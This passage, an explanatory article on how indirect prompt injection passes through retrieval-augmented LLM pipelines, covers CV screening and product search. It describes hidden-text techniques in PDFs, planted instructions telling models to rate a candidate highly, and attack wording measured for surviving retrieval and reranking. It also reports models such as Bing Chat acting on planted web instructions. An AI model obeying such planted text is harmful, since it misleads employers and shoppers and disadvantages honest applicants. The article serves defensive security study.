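# How prompt injection in documents persists through a retrieval-augmented LLM pipeline

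## What a retrieval pipeline does with a document

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a large language model (LLM) with outside documents when it answers a request. The system fetches documents relevant to the request and places their text in the model's prompt, the text from which the model produces its answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a team at Facebook (now Meta) that introduced it in 2020. A language model's own knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and on unfamiliar questions the model can produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Fetching documents eases both problems, and an organisation can update the system by changing its document collection instead of retraining the model.

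The method also lets whoever writes a document have some influence on the answer. This is usually desirable, since a user who asks about a washing machine wants an answer based on the manual. But someone other than the user can also plant text in a document to change what the model does, such as a line in a CV instructing it to rate the candidate highly. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The injected text passes through a chain of stages, or pipeline, before it can affect anyone, and what happens to it depends on how each stage works.

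### From file to prompt

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi et al., 2026) divides a retrieval pipeline's work into two phases. The system builds a searchable index of its documents ahead of time. When a query arrives, it searches the index, assembles a prompt and generates an answer.

Indexing begins with text extraction. A PDF stores characters together with their fonts, colours and positions on the page, while a language model usually needs plain text. Mu and colleagues list DeepDoc, MinerU and Docling among the parsing tools that do the conversion. A parser that copies the stored characters drops their appearance, so words that no human reader could see on the page can look the same as the rest of the extracted text.

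The system then splits long documents into passages, a step called chunking. Mu and colleagues write that passages that are too long bury their main idea, while those that are too short break up the meaning. In a forty-page report, chunking may put an injected sentence in a different passage from the content people search for, so the system may fetch one without the other.

Next, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The retriever, the stage that selects documents, converts the query in the same way and looks for the nearest vectors. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

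similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the query's vector, d is the passage's vector, the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and the bars mean a vector's length. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, where real ones have hundreds or thousands. A job description at (3, 4) and a CV at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. If the candidate adds a block of text unrelated to the job, the CV's vector might move to (5, 0). Its similarity would then fall to 15/25, or 0.6, and other CVs would rank above it. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in product search, where planted text sometimes made a document lose its place in the results.

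Some retrievers compare words instead of vectors. The best-known method, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Mu and colleagues report that systems now commonly combine keyword and vector search. Added text can therefore raise a document's score as well as lower it. For example, a CV that repeats words from the job description will tend to score better on word overlap.

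Many systems add a reranker, which reorders the retrieved documents and usually drops the lowest-ranked ones. Vector search compares lists of numbers computed separately for the query and each passage, which is fast enough for millions of passages. A reranker processes the query and the candidates in finer detail and takes more computation per document, so it handles only a short list. Increasingly, the reranker is a language model. In that case, a model that can follow instructions receives the injected text before the generator, the model that writes the answer, receives anything.

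Yin and colleagues describe these cuts with four numbers. The collection holds N documents, the retriever passes n of them to the reranker, the reranker passes k to the generator, and the generator names m in its answer. In their experiments on product recommendation, n was 10, k was 5 and m was 3. A document has to make the top n and then the top k before its text can influence the generator.

The system then builds the prompt by joining the operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of the surviving documents, and the generator writes an answer from it. Palanisamy and colleagues consider this assembly a neglected weak point because a prompt has limited room. The software has to decide what to put first, what to shorten and what to leave out, and one document can displace another.

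This description fits a system that searches once and then answers. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of newer designs, describes "agentic" systems in which the model decides when to search, writes its own queries and searches again based on what it finds. In these systems, injected text in an early result can also affect later searches.

### Why instructions and documents mix

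A recruitment system's prompt might contain the employer's instructions to the model, then the job description, then a candidate's CV. A person reading it would see that the candidate wrote the CV and has no authority to give the model instructions. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. It computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probabilities therefore depend on both the employer's words and the candidate's. Training makes the model likely to act on text that reads as an instruction, and no separate mechanism checks whether the author of that text had the right to give one.

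In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. David C argues that this fix relies on a distinction between commands and data that databases make and language models don't. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

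Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares LLMs to older telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices. Callers who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Signaling System 7, a standard that came into use in the 1980s, fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. A prompt that contains someone else's document resembles the older network because it carries instructions and data together.

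Developers try to mark the parts of a prompt with role tags, which label text as coming from the operator, the user, the model itself or an outside source such as a web page, and they train models to give outside text no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally represent text according to these tags. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags in turn, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded the text. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only from differences caused by the tag.

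They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening and found that its results depended on the style of the writing, while the tags had almost no effect. With correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With every tag removed, the figure was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, it was 85% again, and the passages' average probability of being user text was only 2%.

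The gardening test covers one conversation and one fairly small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report similar patterns in other models. They also found that, in 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data through planted text, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. A correlation this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that role tags work as a barrier, though it does not prove that confusion is the only cause. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

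Role confusion explains instruction injection better than data injection. An instruction injection tells the model what to do, such as how to rate a candidate, and works only if the model follows text it should have treated as part of a document. A data injection instead adds claims or keywords meant to sway the result, such as a qualification the candidate never earned. A model that kept perfect track of who wrote what could still accept the false qualification, because a CV is supposed to supply facts about the candidate. Better separation of instructions from documents would therefore do little to prevent data injection.

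### Direct and indirect injection

David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. This definition covers two different situations.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the text, sees the reply, and is usually trying to get the model to break its operator's rules. Early discussion of prompt injection assumed this arrangement. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of indirect injection. Once applications fetch outside text, an attacker can plant words in a web page or an email and wait for someone else's model to read them. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the planted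 words, but receives an answer that the attacker helped to shape.

The route also affects which safeguards apply. When Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, it ended the session if a user typed certain forbidden prompts but acted on such prompts when they came from a web page. The researchers placed their instructions in parts of the page that a visitor would not see. The products they tested have changed a great deal since, and the demonstrations were individual examples, many of them in mock applications the researchers had built. They show that indirect injection can work but don't measure how often it does.

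Greshake and colleagues also distinguished passive from active delivery. In passive delivery, the attacker publishes a page and relies on a search to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text to the model, for instance in an email that an automated assistant will process.

Prompt injection can occur without malice. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, includes a scenario in which a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to identify applications written by AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction uses a language model to improve a CV for the post and accidentally triggers the company's detection.

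### A hiring pipeline

As a hypothetical example, an employer advertises a job that asks for eight years' experience and receives 200 CVs.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 200 CV files | 200 plain texts |
| Retrieval | 200 texts and the job description | The 20 CVs closest to the job description |
| Summarising | The full text of one CV at a time | A summary of 100 words |
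| Scoring | The full text of the same CV | A score from 0 to 10 |
| Checking | The summary and the score | Approval or rejection of the result |

CVs are short, so the system embeds each one whole instead of splitting it into passages, and there is no reranker. The summariser and the scorer are language models whose prompts contain the text of the CV. The checker, another model placed at the end to catch mistakes, receives the summary and the score but not the CV. For an 800-word CV, the summary is 100 words long.

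One candidate has three years' experience and has added a line to their CV asking any model that processes the file for a favourable assessment. Suppose this CV is among the 20 that the retriever selects.

### Three ways an injection can persist

**The instruction is copied onward.** The summariser may reproduce the candidate's line in its summary, perhaps because it treats the line as part of the CV's content. The checker, or any other model that later processes the summary, then receives the instruction directly and may act on it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this persistence in a mock assistant with a memory. Planted text led the model to save part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the earlier conversation, when the saved text took effect again. In another demonstration, a model that could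 read and send email forwarded the planted text to the user's contacts, where other models might process it. In all these cases the words of the instruction are still present, so a detector, a program that inspects text for injections, could find them.

**The content of a summary changes.** The summariser acts on the candidate's line without repeating it, so the summary omits the shortage of experience or describes the candidate as an outstanding match. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to misreport search results in this way. A data injection can have the same effect without any instruction if the summariser repeats a false claim as fact. The checker receives a hundred words of ordinary praise, much like the summary of a strong candidate.

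**A score or decision changes.** The scorer gives the candidate a 9, but the same CV without the added line would have earned a 5. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, an honest CV could produce any of them, so a reader can't tell from the 9 alone that the added line caused it.

When the injected line changes the summary or the score, the instruction itself doesn't appear in the output. A detector that scans the output for commands will correctly find none, because the command is only in the CV. Finding the cause requires checking the original file, or running the same CV with and without the added line and comparing the results. The damage can also pass through stages that work as intended. If the employer changed the design so that the scorer read only the summaries, the scorer would never see the candidate's line but would still give a high mark to a summary that falsely praised the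 candidate.

### When nothing has to be retrieved

In the hiring pipeline, 180 of the 200 CVs never reach a language model after the search, so a planted instruction in the CV that ranks sixtieth has no effect on any summary or score. Mu and colleagues state the general rule that, in an attack on a document collection, the planted text must keep the document close enough to the query for the retriever to select it and must also mislead the generator. These demands can conflict because words addressed to a model seldom match a job description, and adding more of them may move the CV further from the query.

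Many systems impose no such test. David C's own illustration is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each candidate's CV without searching first. An email assistant that processes every incoming message works the same way, which makes active delivery possible. The employer in the example could remove the retrieval stage and have the models summarise and score all 200 CVs. That would take ten times as many model calls and might be fairer to candidates with unusual careers, but it would also pass every applicant's text to the summariser and the scorer after only text extraction.

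## Hidden text in real CVs and how it enters the pipeline

Text extraction, the first stage of the hiring pipeline, can pick up words that no recruiter would see on the page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched for such words in 196,682 CVs held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their main detector flagged hidden injections in 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text consisted of lists of skills, descriptions of past jobs and phrases copied from job advertisements, with no instruction to a model.

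The CVs came from two collections, with names and contact details removed. The first has 83,277 CVs from July 2024 to November 2025, taken from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The second has 113,405 CVs from July 2019 to December 2025, taken from applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store and manage applications.

hireEZ has an interest in the results. One of the researchers works there, and the company uses both of the study's detectors in its products. Privacy rules and contracts prevent the researchers from releasing the CVs, so outsiders can run the published detectors on other collections but can't repeat the count.

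### Why a parser extracts text that people can't see

A PDF page is a series of drawing commands. Different commands select a font and size, set a colour, move to a position on the page, and draw a string of characters. A PDF viewer carries out these commands and displays the result, while a text extractor mainly collects the strings. If the commands draw white characters on a white page, a person sees blank space, but the extractor copies the characters along with the visible text.

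*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes many other ways to hide text. The characters can be too small to read, lie beneath an image or sit beyond the edge of the page. PDF also has a rendering mode that neither outlines nor fills letters, and layers that an author can switch off.

Extractors differ in which hidden text they collect, so the same CV could deliver an injection to one employer's models and not to another's. Murray reports that pdftotext, a common extraction program, skips text in switched-off layers and text outside the page's outer boundary, while ChatGPT could use both when given the PDF directly. His evidence about ChatGPT is a saved conversation from August 2025, and the product may behave differently now.

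An employer could instead turn each page into an image and use optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies letters from their shapes. This would leave out most hidden text, but Murray's OCR program could still read nearly white text on a white background that a person would miss, so he had to blur low-contrast areas first. OCR also misreads some visible text, which could harm honest applicants.

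Once text extraction has discarded colour and font size, hidden keywords count as much as visible ones. Suppose a job advertisement names six software tools, and a candidate lists three of them visibly in a CV and adds the other three in tiny white type. A system that counts matching keywords then scores the CV six out of six instead of three. The retriever also becomes more likely to select the CV.

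### Detecting hidden text from its appearance

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that examine the PDF while information about its appearance is still available. The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) first takes four measurements of each piece of text.

| Measurement | HCD flags the text when |
|---|---|
| Font size | It is below a threshold of about 4 points |
| Colour distance | The text and background colours are less than 15 units apart |
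| Visual variance | The standard deviation of pixel intensity in the area is below 3.0 |
| Ink density | Fewer than 1.5% of the area's pixels differ from the background |

Colour distance treats the red, green and blue values of a colour, each from 0 to 255, as coordinates:

distance = √((R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²)

Black text on a white page has a distance of about 442. Text coloured (250, 250, 250) on a white background of (255, 255, 255) has a distance of √75, or about 8.7, so HCD flags it. Visual variance and ink density depend on the rendered page, so they can reveal text that has a normal size and colour in the file but leaves no visible mark.

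If none of the measurements flags anything, HCD classifies the CV as benign. About 2% of CVs go on to a language model, GPT-5 in this study, which receives only the flagged excerpts. It classifies each excerpt as an attempt to manipulate screening or as an accident, such as a fragment of a watermark. HCD flags the CV if the model classifies at least one excerpt as a manipulation attempt.

This second step is meant to judge intent, but the model's only evidence is the hidden words. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University news article (Kingery, 2026), Tianlong Chen, one of the study's researchers, cautions that some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text. A hidden skills list from a template could look the same as one an applicant added on purpose, so a flag is weak evidence of dishonesty.

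The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) converts every page to an image and extracts the text separately. A vision-language model then compares the two, lists any text missing from the images, and judges whether the difference looks deliberate. Because VDA has no fixed rules about size or colour, it could catch a new hiding method that HCD's measurements miss. However, the model has to match a long text against several images, and it sometimes reports that plainly visible words are missing.

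VDA is also much slower and more expensive than HCD, averaging 24.82 seconds and $0.0134 per CV, compared with 1.35 seconds and $0.0001. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the full collection would cost about $2,680 to process with VDA and about $20 with HCD, and they used HCD for the full count.

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, also compares extracted text with what appears on the page, but it first searches for phrases that resemble known instructions and then applies OCR only to the areas around them. It found the hidden instructions in all 64 of Murray's PDF CVs that contained them. He had found the CVs by searching the web for similar phrases, so the test is weak evidence that PhantomLint can detect unusual wording. A hidden list of programming languages would contain no suspicious phrase, so PhantomLint would never check whether it was visible. HCD checks visibility first, so it can find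 both kinds of injection.

However, appearance alone may not be enough to detect an injection. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, some with hidden instructions and some with harmless changes made to resemble them. They measured detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged documents that contain injections) and recall (the share of injected documents that the detector finds). Two models trained only on the PDFs' structure scored 0.50 and 0.65, while one that also used the words scored 0.96. The last detector still wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. At that rate, a collection in which 1% of CVs contained injections would produce about four false alarms for every real case. The files were synthetic, so the rate on real CVs could be quite different.

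### How accurate the CV detectors were

Zhang and colleagues compared HCD and VDA on 62,029 CVs that both had processed successfully, then reviewed some of each result by hand.

| Result | CVs | Reviewed by hand | Confirmed injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only HCD flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only VDA flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

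The researchers estimated precision by applying the rates from the hand review to each group. HCD flagged 793 CVs. They counted as correct all 517 that VDA also flagged and 60% of the other 276, which gives about 683 correct flags and a precision of 86.1%. The same method gives VDA 558 correct flags out of 602, a precision of 92.7%. HCD's false alarms included decorative text and unusual headers, while VDA's often came from model errors that marked visible text as missing.

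The study did not measure exact recall, because that would have required someone to inspect all 61,151 CVs that neither detector flagged. The hand-reviewed sample of 100 contained no injections, but if 3% of the unflagged CVs had hidden injections, a random sample of that size would contain none about one time in twenty. At that rate the detectors would have missed more than 1,800 CVs, compared with the roughly 720 in which they found genuine injections. The agreement between two quite different methods makes such a large number unlikely, though the hand review can't rule it out.

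HCD found about 94% of the roughly 720 genuine cases that at least one of the two detectors found, and VDA found about 77%. These percentages are higher than true recall if both detectors missed some of the same CVs.

The comparison also leaves out about 21,000 of the 83,277 CVs in the job-matching collection, because at least one detector failed to produce a valid result for them. The main cause was VDA timing out, typically on unusually long documents. The precision figures may therefore not apply to long CVs.

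About 1% is a fair summary of how many CVs contain injections, but the true figure could be somewhat lower or higher. Zhang and colleagues call their 1% estimate a conservative lower bound because HCD may have missed some injections, yet HCD also produces false alarms. If its precision was 86.1% across both collections, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged CVs contained real injections, or 0.9% of all the CVs.

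### Changes from 2019 to 2025

In the tracking-system collection, HCD flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of CVs in each half-year from late 2019 to late 2023. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the job-matching collection, the rate also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

These figures fit poorly with the paper's abstract, which describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. The rate was higher in 2024 than before, but by the end of 2025 it had returned to its earlier range in the collection with the longer history. Kingery writes that "the numbers rose sevenfold" between July 2024 and November 2025. This probably refers to the estimated number of injected CVs per month, which rose in the paper's data because hireEZ received more CVs overall. Since the rate fell by about a third, a sevenfold rise in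 injected CVs would require roughly ten times as many CVs in total. An employer would have more cases to deal with even though applicants had not become more likely to hide text.

The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that applicants later became more cautious as employers learned about it. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test either. It also doesn't find a single profession responsible. Engineering and IT had the most flagged CVs, largely because many of the applicants came from those fields, and their rates were close to the average.

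The flagged CVs from 2019 mainly contained hidden skills, experience or job-related text, and they date from before employers commonly used language models for screening. Zhang and colleagues infer that applicants were trying to influence keyword searches and older matching software. Much of what the study counts as prompt injection may therefore continue this older practice, although hidden keywords can also affect a language model.

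### Hidden claims are more common than hidden instructions

A language model classified 90.5% of the flagged CVs in the job-matching collection and 95.7% of those in the tracking-system collection as data injections. These percentages imply that about 140 of the 196,682 CVs, or roughly one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction.

About 60% of the instruction injections combined several techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its task and then describing the applicant as highly qualified. Another 28% were simple requests to hire the person. The researchers found none of the machine-generated strings, often meaningless to people, that appear in many academic attacks. Hidden skills were the most common kind of data injection. Other CVs contained invented work histories, hidden certificates or requirements copied word for word from a job posting.

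Zhang and colleagues offer a possible reason data injections are so common. Many screening systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills, education and experience, then compare those fields with the job's requirements. The software may discard a request to hire the applicant because it fits none of the fields, but a hidden skill fits the skills field, where it looks the same as the applicant's other skills. They didn't test this explanation on a working system, and applicants copying each other's tricks could have produced the same pattern.

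Data injection is a serious problem for filters that look for commands. The researchers tested three general-purpose detectors on the text of 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained confirmed injections. PromptGuard is a small classifier from Meta, trained on examples of attacks. PromptArmor asks a language model whether the text contains an injection. DataSentinel uses a model that its developers trained to be especially sensitive to injected instructions.

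| Detector | What it examines | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCD | Appearance, then hidden words | 86.1% | Not measured |
| VDA | Page images and extracted text | 92.7% | Not measured |
| PromptArmor | Extracted text | 58.3% | 7.0% |
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 45.5% | 5.0% |
| DataSentinel | Extracted text | 0.9% | 87.0% |

PromptArmor found seven of the 100 injected CVs and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 CVs. The figures for HCD and VDA come from the earlier hand review. Zhang and colleagues couldn't score them fairly on this test because both had already flagged its 100 injected CVs.

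The type of injection explains much of the poor recall. A detector that receives only extracted text can't distinguish a hidden skill from a visible one, even if it recognises commands well.

Injections are also harder to detect in long CVs. Zhang and colleagues argue that a short injection gets lost among the legitimate text around it. PromptGuard can process only 512 tokens at a time, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *Prompt Guard 86M*, which recommends splitting longer inputs into segments. An 800-word CV has roughly 1,000 tokens, so a single pass would cover only about half of it. Splitting the CV would let the detector process all of it, but a segment containing a hidden skills list would still look normal.

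Detecting injections remains difficult even when they are all instructions. In *RAPIDS*, Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), researchers at the job site Indeed, tested detectors on the extracted text of 1,945 real CVs, 168 of which contained such injections. A list of 35 suspicious phrases caught 37% of them. Three general-purpose detectors caught between 1% and 6%, and another caught 67%, but most of the CVs it flagged contained no injection. One of the weakest, Sentinel-v2, improved from 2% to 89% after the researchers trained it on CVs with synthetic injections. Most of the cases it still missed were short, plainly worded requests. Augey and colleagues attribute these misses partly to the rest of the CV diluting the request.

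GPT-5 caught 99% of the 168 cases. This may overstate its ability, because a language model had picked out the suspicious CVs for the test and could have missed others. Still, the results suggest that a larger model, or a small one trained on CVs, can find most instructions in long documents, though not that either could find hidden skills from the text alone.

Augey and colleagues estimate that at least 0.01% of the CVs uploaded to Indeed contain injections, about a hundredth of hireEZ's rate. The two companies have different applicants and used different detectors, but much of the gap probably comes from what each one counted. Indeed's researchers looked for attempts to direct the model, while most of hireEZ's cases were hidden claims. Kingery's article refers to "hidden instructions" in at least 1% of CVs, which would mislead an employer choosing a filter.

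### Visible injections and effects on hiring

The hireEZ study can't count visible injections. Both of its detectors look for differences between the extracted text and the visible page, so they would miss an invented qualification in ordinary black type or a visible sentence addressed to an AI system. Murray's collection included two PDF CVs with visible instructions alongside the 64 with hidden ones, but his web searches don't show how common either is. Some researchers wouldn't count false claims as injections anyway. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, treats visible fabrications as a problem of truthfulness instead.

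A language model receives the same words whether a qualification is visible or hidden, but a recruiter can question a visible claim in an interview and may never learn of a hidden one. Hidden claims can also be true, since an applicant might hide a long list of real skills to keep the page tidy while still matching keyword searches. HCD doesn't verify qualifications, so the 1% figure measures apparent attempts to influence screening with hidden text, not how many applicants lied.

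The study also does not show whether hidden text changed any applicant's ranking. The CVs came without records of hiring decisions, and the researchers did not test injections on live systems because this could have harmed applicants. Kingery quotes Neil Gong, one of the researchers, as saying that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study contains no evidence for this. According to Kingery, people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions. A hidden skill could still affect which CVs the software recommends to them, or it could have no effect because the applicant already met the requirements. Zhang and colleagues leave the effect on recommendations to future work.

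## Product search: which injected documents survive retrieval and reranking

The hireEZ study counted hidden text in CVs but couldn't show whether any of it changed a ranking. Product search is easier to test because researchers can add text to a listing, repeat the search and compare the results. Yin and colleagues did this with Amazon product data and found that the wording of the added text made a large difference. Text refined by a language model got a poorly placed product recommended in 40% to 54% of searches. A fixed instruction to the model succeeded in about 15%, and strings of tokens computed from the model's internals succeeded in 2% or less.

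Sellers have an obvious interest in such text. Rewriting web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, point out that GEO studies typically place the altered document directly in the model's prompt. Such a test measures what the generator does with the document, but not whether the document would survive retrieval and reranking.

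### The pipeline and its three measures

The product data comes from a public collection in which people labelled Amazon products as exact matches for a search, substitutes, complements or irrelevant. Yin and colleagues kept the 1,294 searches with at least 40 labelled products. They drew 200 of these to test BM25, the keyword retriever, and 200 to test a dense retriever, which compares embedding vectors. Each listing consisted of a title and bullet points. As before, the pipeline retrieved ten products, passed five on and recommended three. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, served as both reranker and generator.

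For each search, the researchers first ran the pipeline on unaltered listings. They then added text to the listing that the reranker had placed tenth and, in a separate test, to the one ranked sixth. The generator received only the top five listings, so it could not have recommended either product before the change.

Three measures track the altered product, each as a share of all 200 searches:

- Retrieval survival is the share in which the product is among the ten that the retriever selects.
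- Reranking exposure is the share in which it is among the five that the reranker passes on.
- Generation success is the share in which it is among the three that the generator recommends.

The figures can only fall or stay level from one measure to the next.

The researchers ran two kinds of test. In a frozen-context test, they kept the list of ten retrieved products fixed and swapped in the altered listing at its old position, so retrieval survival is 100% by assumption. Earlier studies usually skipped the reranker too, but Yin and colleagues kept it in most of their frozen-context tests. In an end-to-end test, they put the altered listing back into the collection, rebuilt the index and ran every stage again.

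### Three families of injected text

Fixed override instructions are the simplest attack. The attacker adds the same passage to every listing they alter, instructing the model to judge relevance by a different standard that favours the altered product. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or tailor the passage to the product or the search.

In the second family, a language model drafts the added text and revises it over several rounds based on how the target system ranks the product. Yin and colleagues tested three versions. Review-style text resembles a customer's account of trying several products, and reasoning-style text resembles a buying guide. Both are largely data injections because they contain arguments for the product rather than orders to the model. The third version, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), tries several lines of persuasion or instruction and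 develops the most effective ones.

Gradient-based methods use the model's internal weights to calculate which tokens would make the desired recommendation more likely. The resulting string can be meaningless to a person. Yin and colleagues tested three such methods and optimised them against Qwen3-8B itself, which gave them the best possible conditions.

The table shows generation success for products that began in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers.

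| Added text | Frozen-context test | End-to-end test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed override | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| Review-style | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| Reasoning-style | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Gradient-based, three methods | 1.3% to 2.3% | 0.8% to 2.0% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that both override and gradient-based attacks largely fail before reaching the generator. This fits the results for the override text, which lost two-thirds of its success once the researchers included retrieval. The gradient-based results provide little evidence about retrieval as a defence, because those attacks rarely worked even without it. When the generator received all ten listings directly, with no reranker and the altered one in last place, it recommended that product in only 1% to 2% of searches.

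### Following two injections through the stages

The BM25 results show where override text and review-style text part ways.

| Altered product is | Override text | Review-style text |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 200 searches | 200 searches |
| Among the ten retrieved | 101 (50.5%) | 179 (89.5%) |
| Among the five passed on | 31 (15.5%) | 122 (61.0%) |
| Among the three recommended | 24 (12.0%) | 93 (46.5%) |

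The final success rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

P(recommended) = P(retrieved) × P(passed on, if retrieved) × P(recommended, if passed on)

The product is 0.120 for the override text (0.505 × 0.307 × 0.774) and 0.465 for the review-style text (0.895 × 0.682 × 0.762).

Once an altered listing was in the generator's prompt, the generator recommended it about three times in four with either kind of text. Picking three of the five products at random would select any given one 60% of the time, so both kinds of text did somewhat better than chance. However, the override figure is based on only 31 listings and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 89%.

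Overall, the review-style text succeeded 3.9 times as often as the other kind. Retrieval accounts for a factor of about 1.8 and reranking for about 2.2. The generator contributes almost nothing, so someone who examined only the listings that reached the final prompt would have judged the two kinds of text equally dangerous.

With BM25, TAP survived retrieval in 89.5% of searches, as often as the review-style text, but the reranker placed it in the top five in only 40.5% (81 products). The generator recommended 79 of those 81. The reranker was the main obstacle for TAP, and a pipeline without one would have been more exposed to it.

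The retrieval and reranking rates can be multiplied only if they come from the same end-to-end run. In the frozen-context test with BM25, the reranker put 65% of the override listings in the top five. Multiplying this by the 50.5% that survive retrieval predicts that about 33% reach the generator, but only 15.5% did. For the review-style text, the same calculation predicts 56%, slightly below the actual 61%. Changing a listing alters its position in the retrieved list and the products around it, so the reranker's input differs from that in the frozen test.

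### Why relevant wording survives retrieval

BM25 takes account of a listing's length as well as the search words it contains. For a single search word, the score is:

score = w × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here w is the word's weight, f is how often the word appears in the listing, L is the listing's length, and A is the average length in the collection. The constant k, commonly 1.2, controls how quickly repetition stops helping, and b, commonly 0.75, controls how much length matters.

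Suppose a listing of average length, 100 words, contains the word "headphones" once, and w is 1. Its score for that word is 2.2/2.2, or 1. If the seller adds 60 words without using "headphones" again, the score drops to 2.2/2.74, or about 0.80. If the 60 words instead include "headphones" twice, f rises to 3 and the score becomes 6.6/4.74, or about 1.39. The first addition could drop the listing out of the ten retrieved, while the second would improve its rank.

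An override instruction that is the same for every product shares few words with any particular search, and it also makes the listing longer. Review-style text discusses the product and what a customer might want from it, so it tends to repeat words from the search.

Dense retrieval produced a similar gap. Override listings survived in 68.0% of searches, compared with 95.0% for review-style text and 98.5% for reasoning-style text. Unrelated words weaken the match here too, though the effect seems to have been smaller than with BM25.

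In the tenth-place test, only reasoning-style text did better end to end than in the frozen context. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the examples used to produce the text, which lead the drafting model to restate the customer's search several times. On the 55 searches common to both retrievers, products with this text ended up about 2.2 places higher with dense retrieval than with BM25 and reached the generator's prompt about 20 percentage points more often. The choice of retriever made little consistent difference for the other attacks.

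A listing's starting position also matters, because a product that barely makes the list can lose its place after a small change. Across all seven methods, about 80% of the altered listings that had been in tenth place survived retrieval, compared with about 89% of those in sixth.

The hidden skills and job-advertisement phrases in hireEZ's CVs resemble the wording that survived in product search, but nobody has shown that the applicants chose them because such wording survives.

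The experiment gives the attacker one large advantage, because the drafting model wrote its text for the exact search used in the test, while a real seller has to guess what customers will type. A buying guide about cordless drills would probably match many searches for drills, though perhaps less closely than the one it was written for. Yin and colleagues didn't test the altered listings on other searches.

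### How a reranker promotes an injection

Injected text can influence a language-model reranker too, so the reranker may not correct the retriever's mistakes. An instruction to judge relevance differently can change the reranker's ordering, just as it might change the generator's answer, and a persuasive review can make a product look like a better match.

Yin and colleagues compared three ways of passing the same ten retrieved products to the generator: all ten in their original order, all ten after reranking, or only the top five after reranking. Reranking all ten raised generation success by an average of 25.5 percentage points for the override text and the three texts refined by a language model, and by 4.5 points for the gradient-based methods.

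Cutting the list to five then lowered success by an average of 4.6 points across the seven methods. The cut hardly affected the override text, because the reranker had usually already moved those listings into the top five. It lowered TAP's success by 17 points, to below its level without a reranker. A reranker can therefore help or hinder an attack, depending on how well the attack's text works on the reranker.

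Position within the list adds to the effect. To isolate it, the researchers moved the altered product between the sixth and tenth positions and kept the other eight products in place. They gave the same list separately to the reranker and the generator. The figures below are for products that originally ranked tenth, averaged over the two retrievers.

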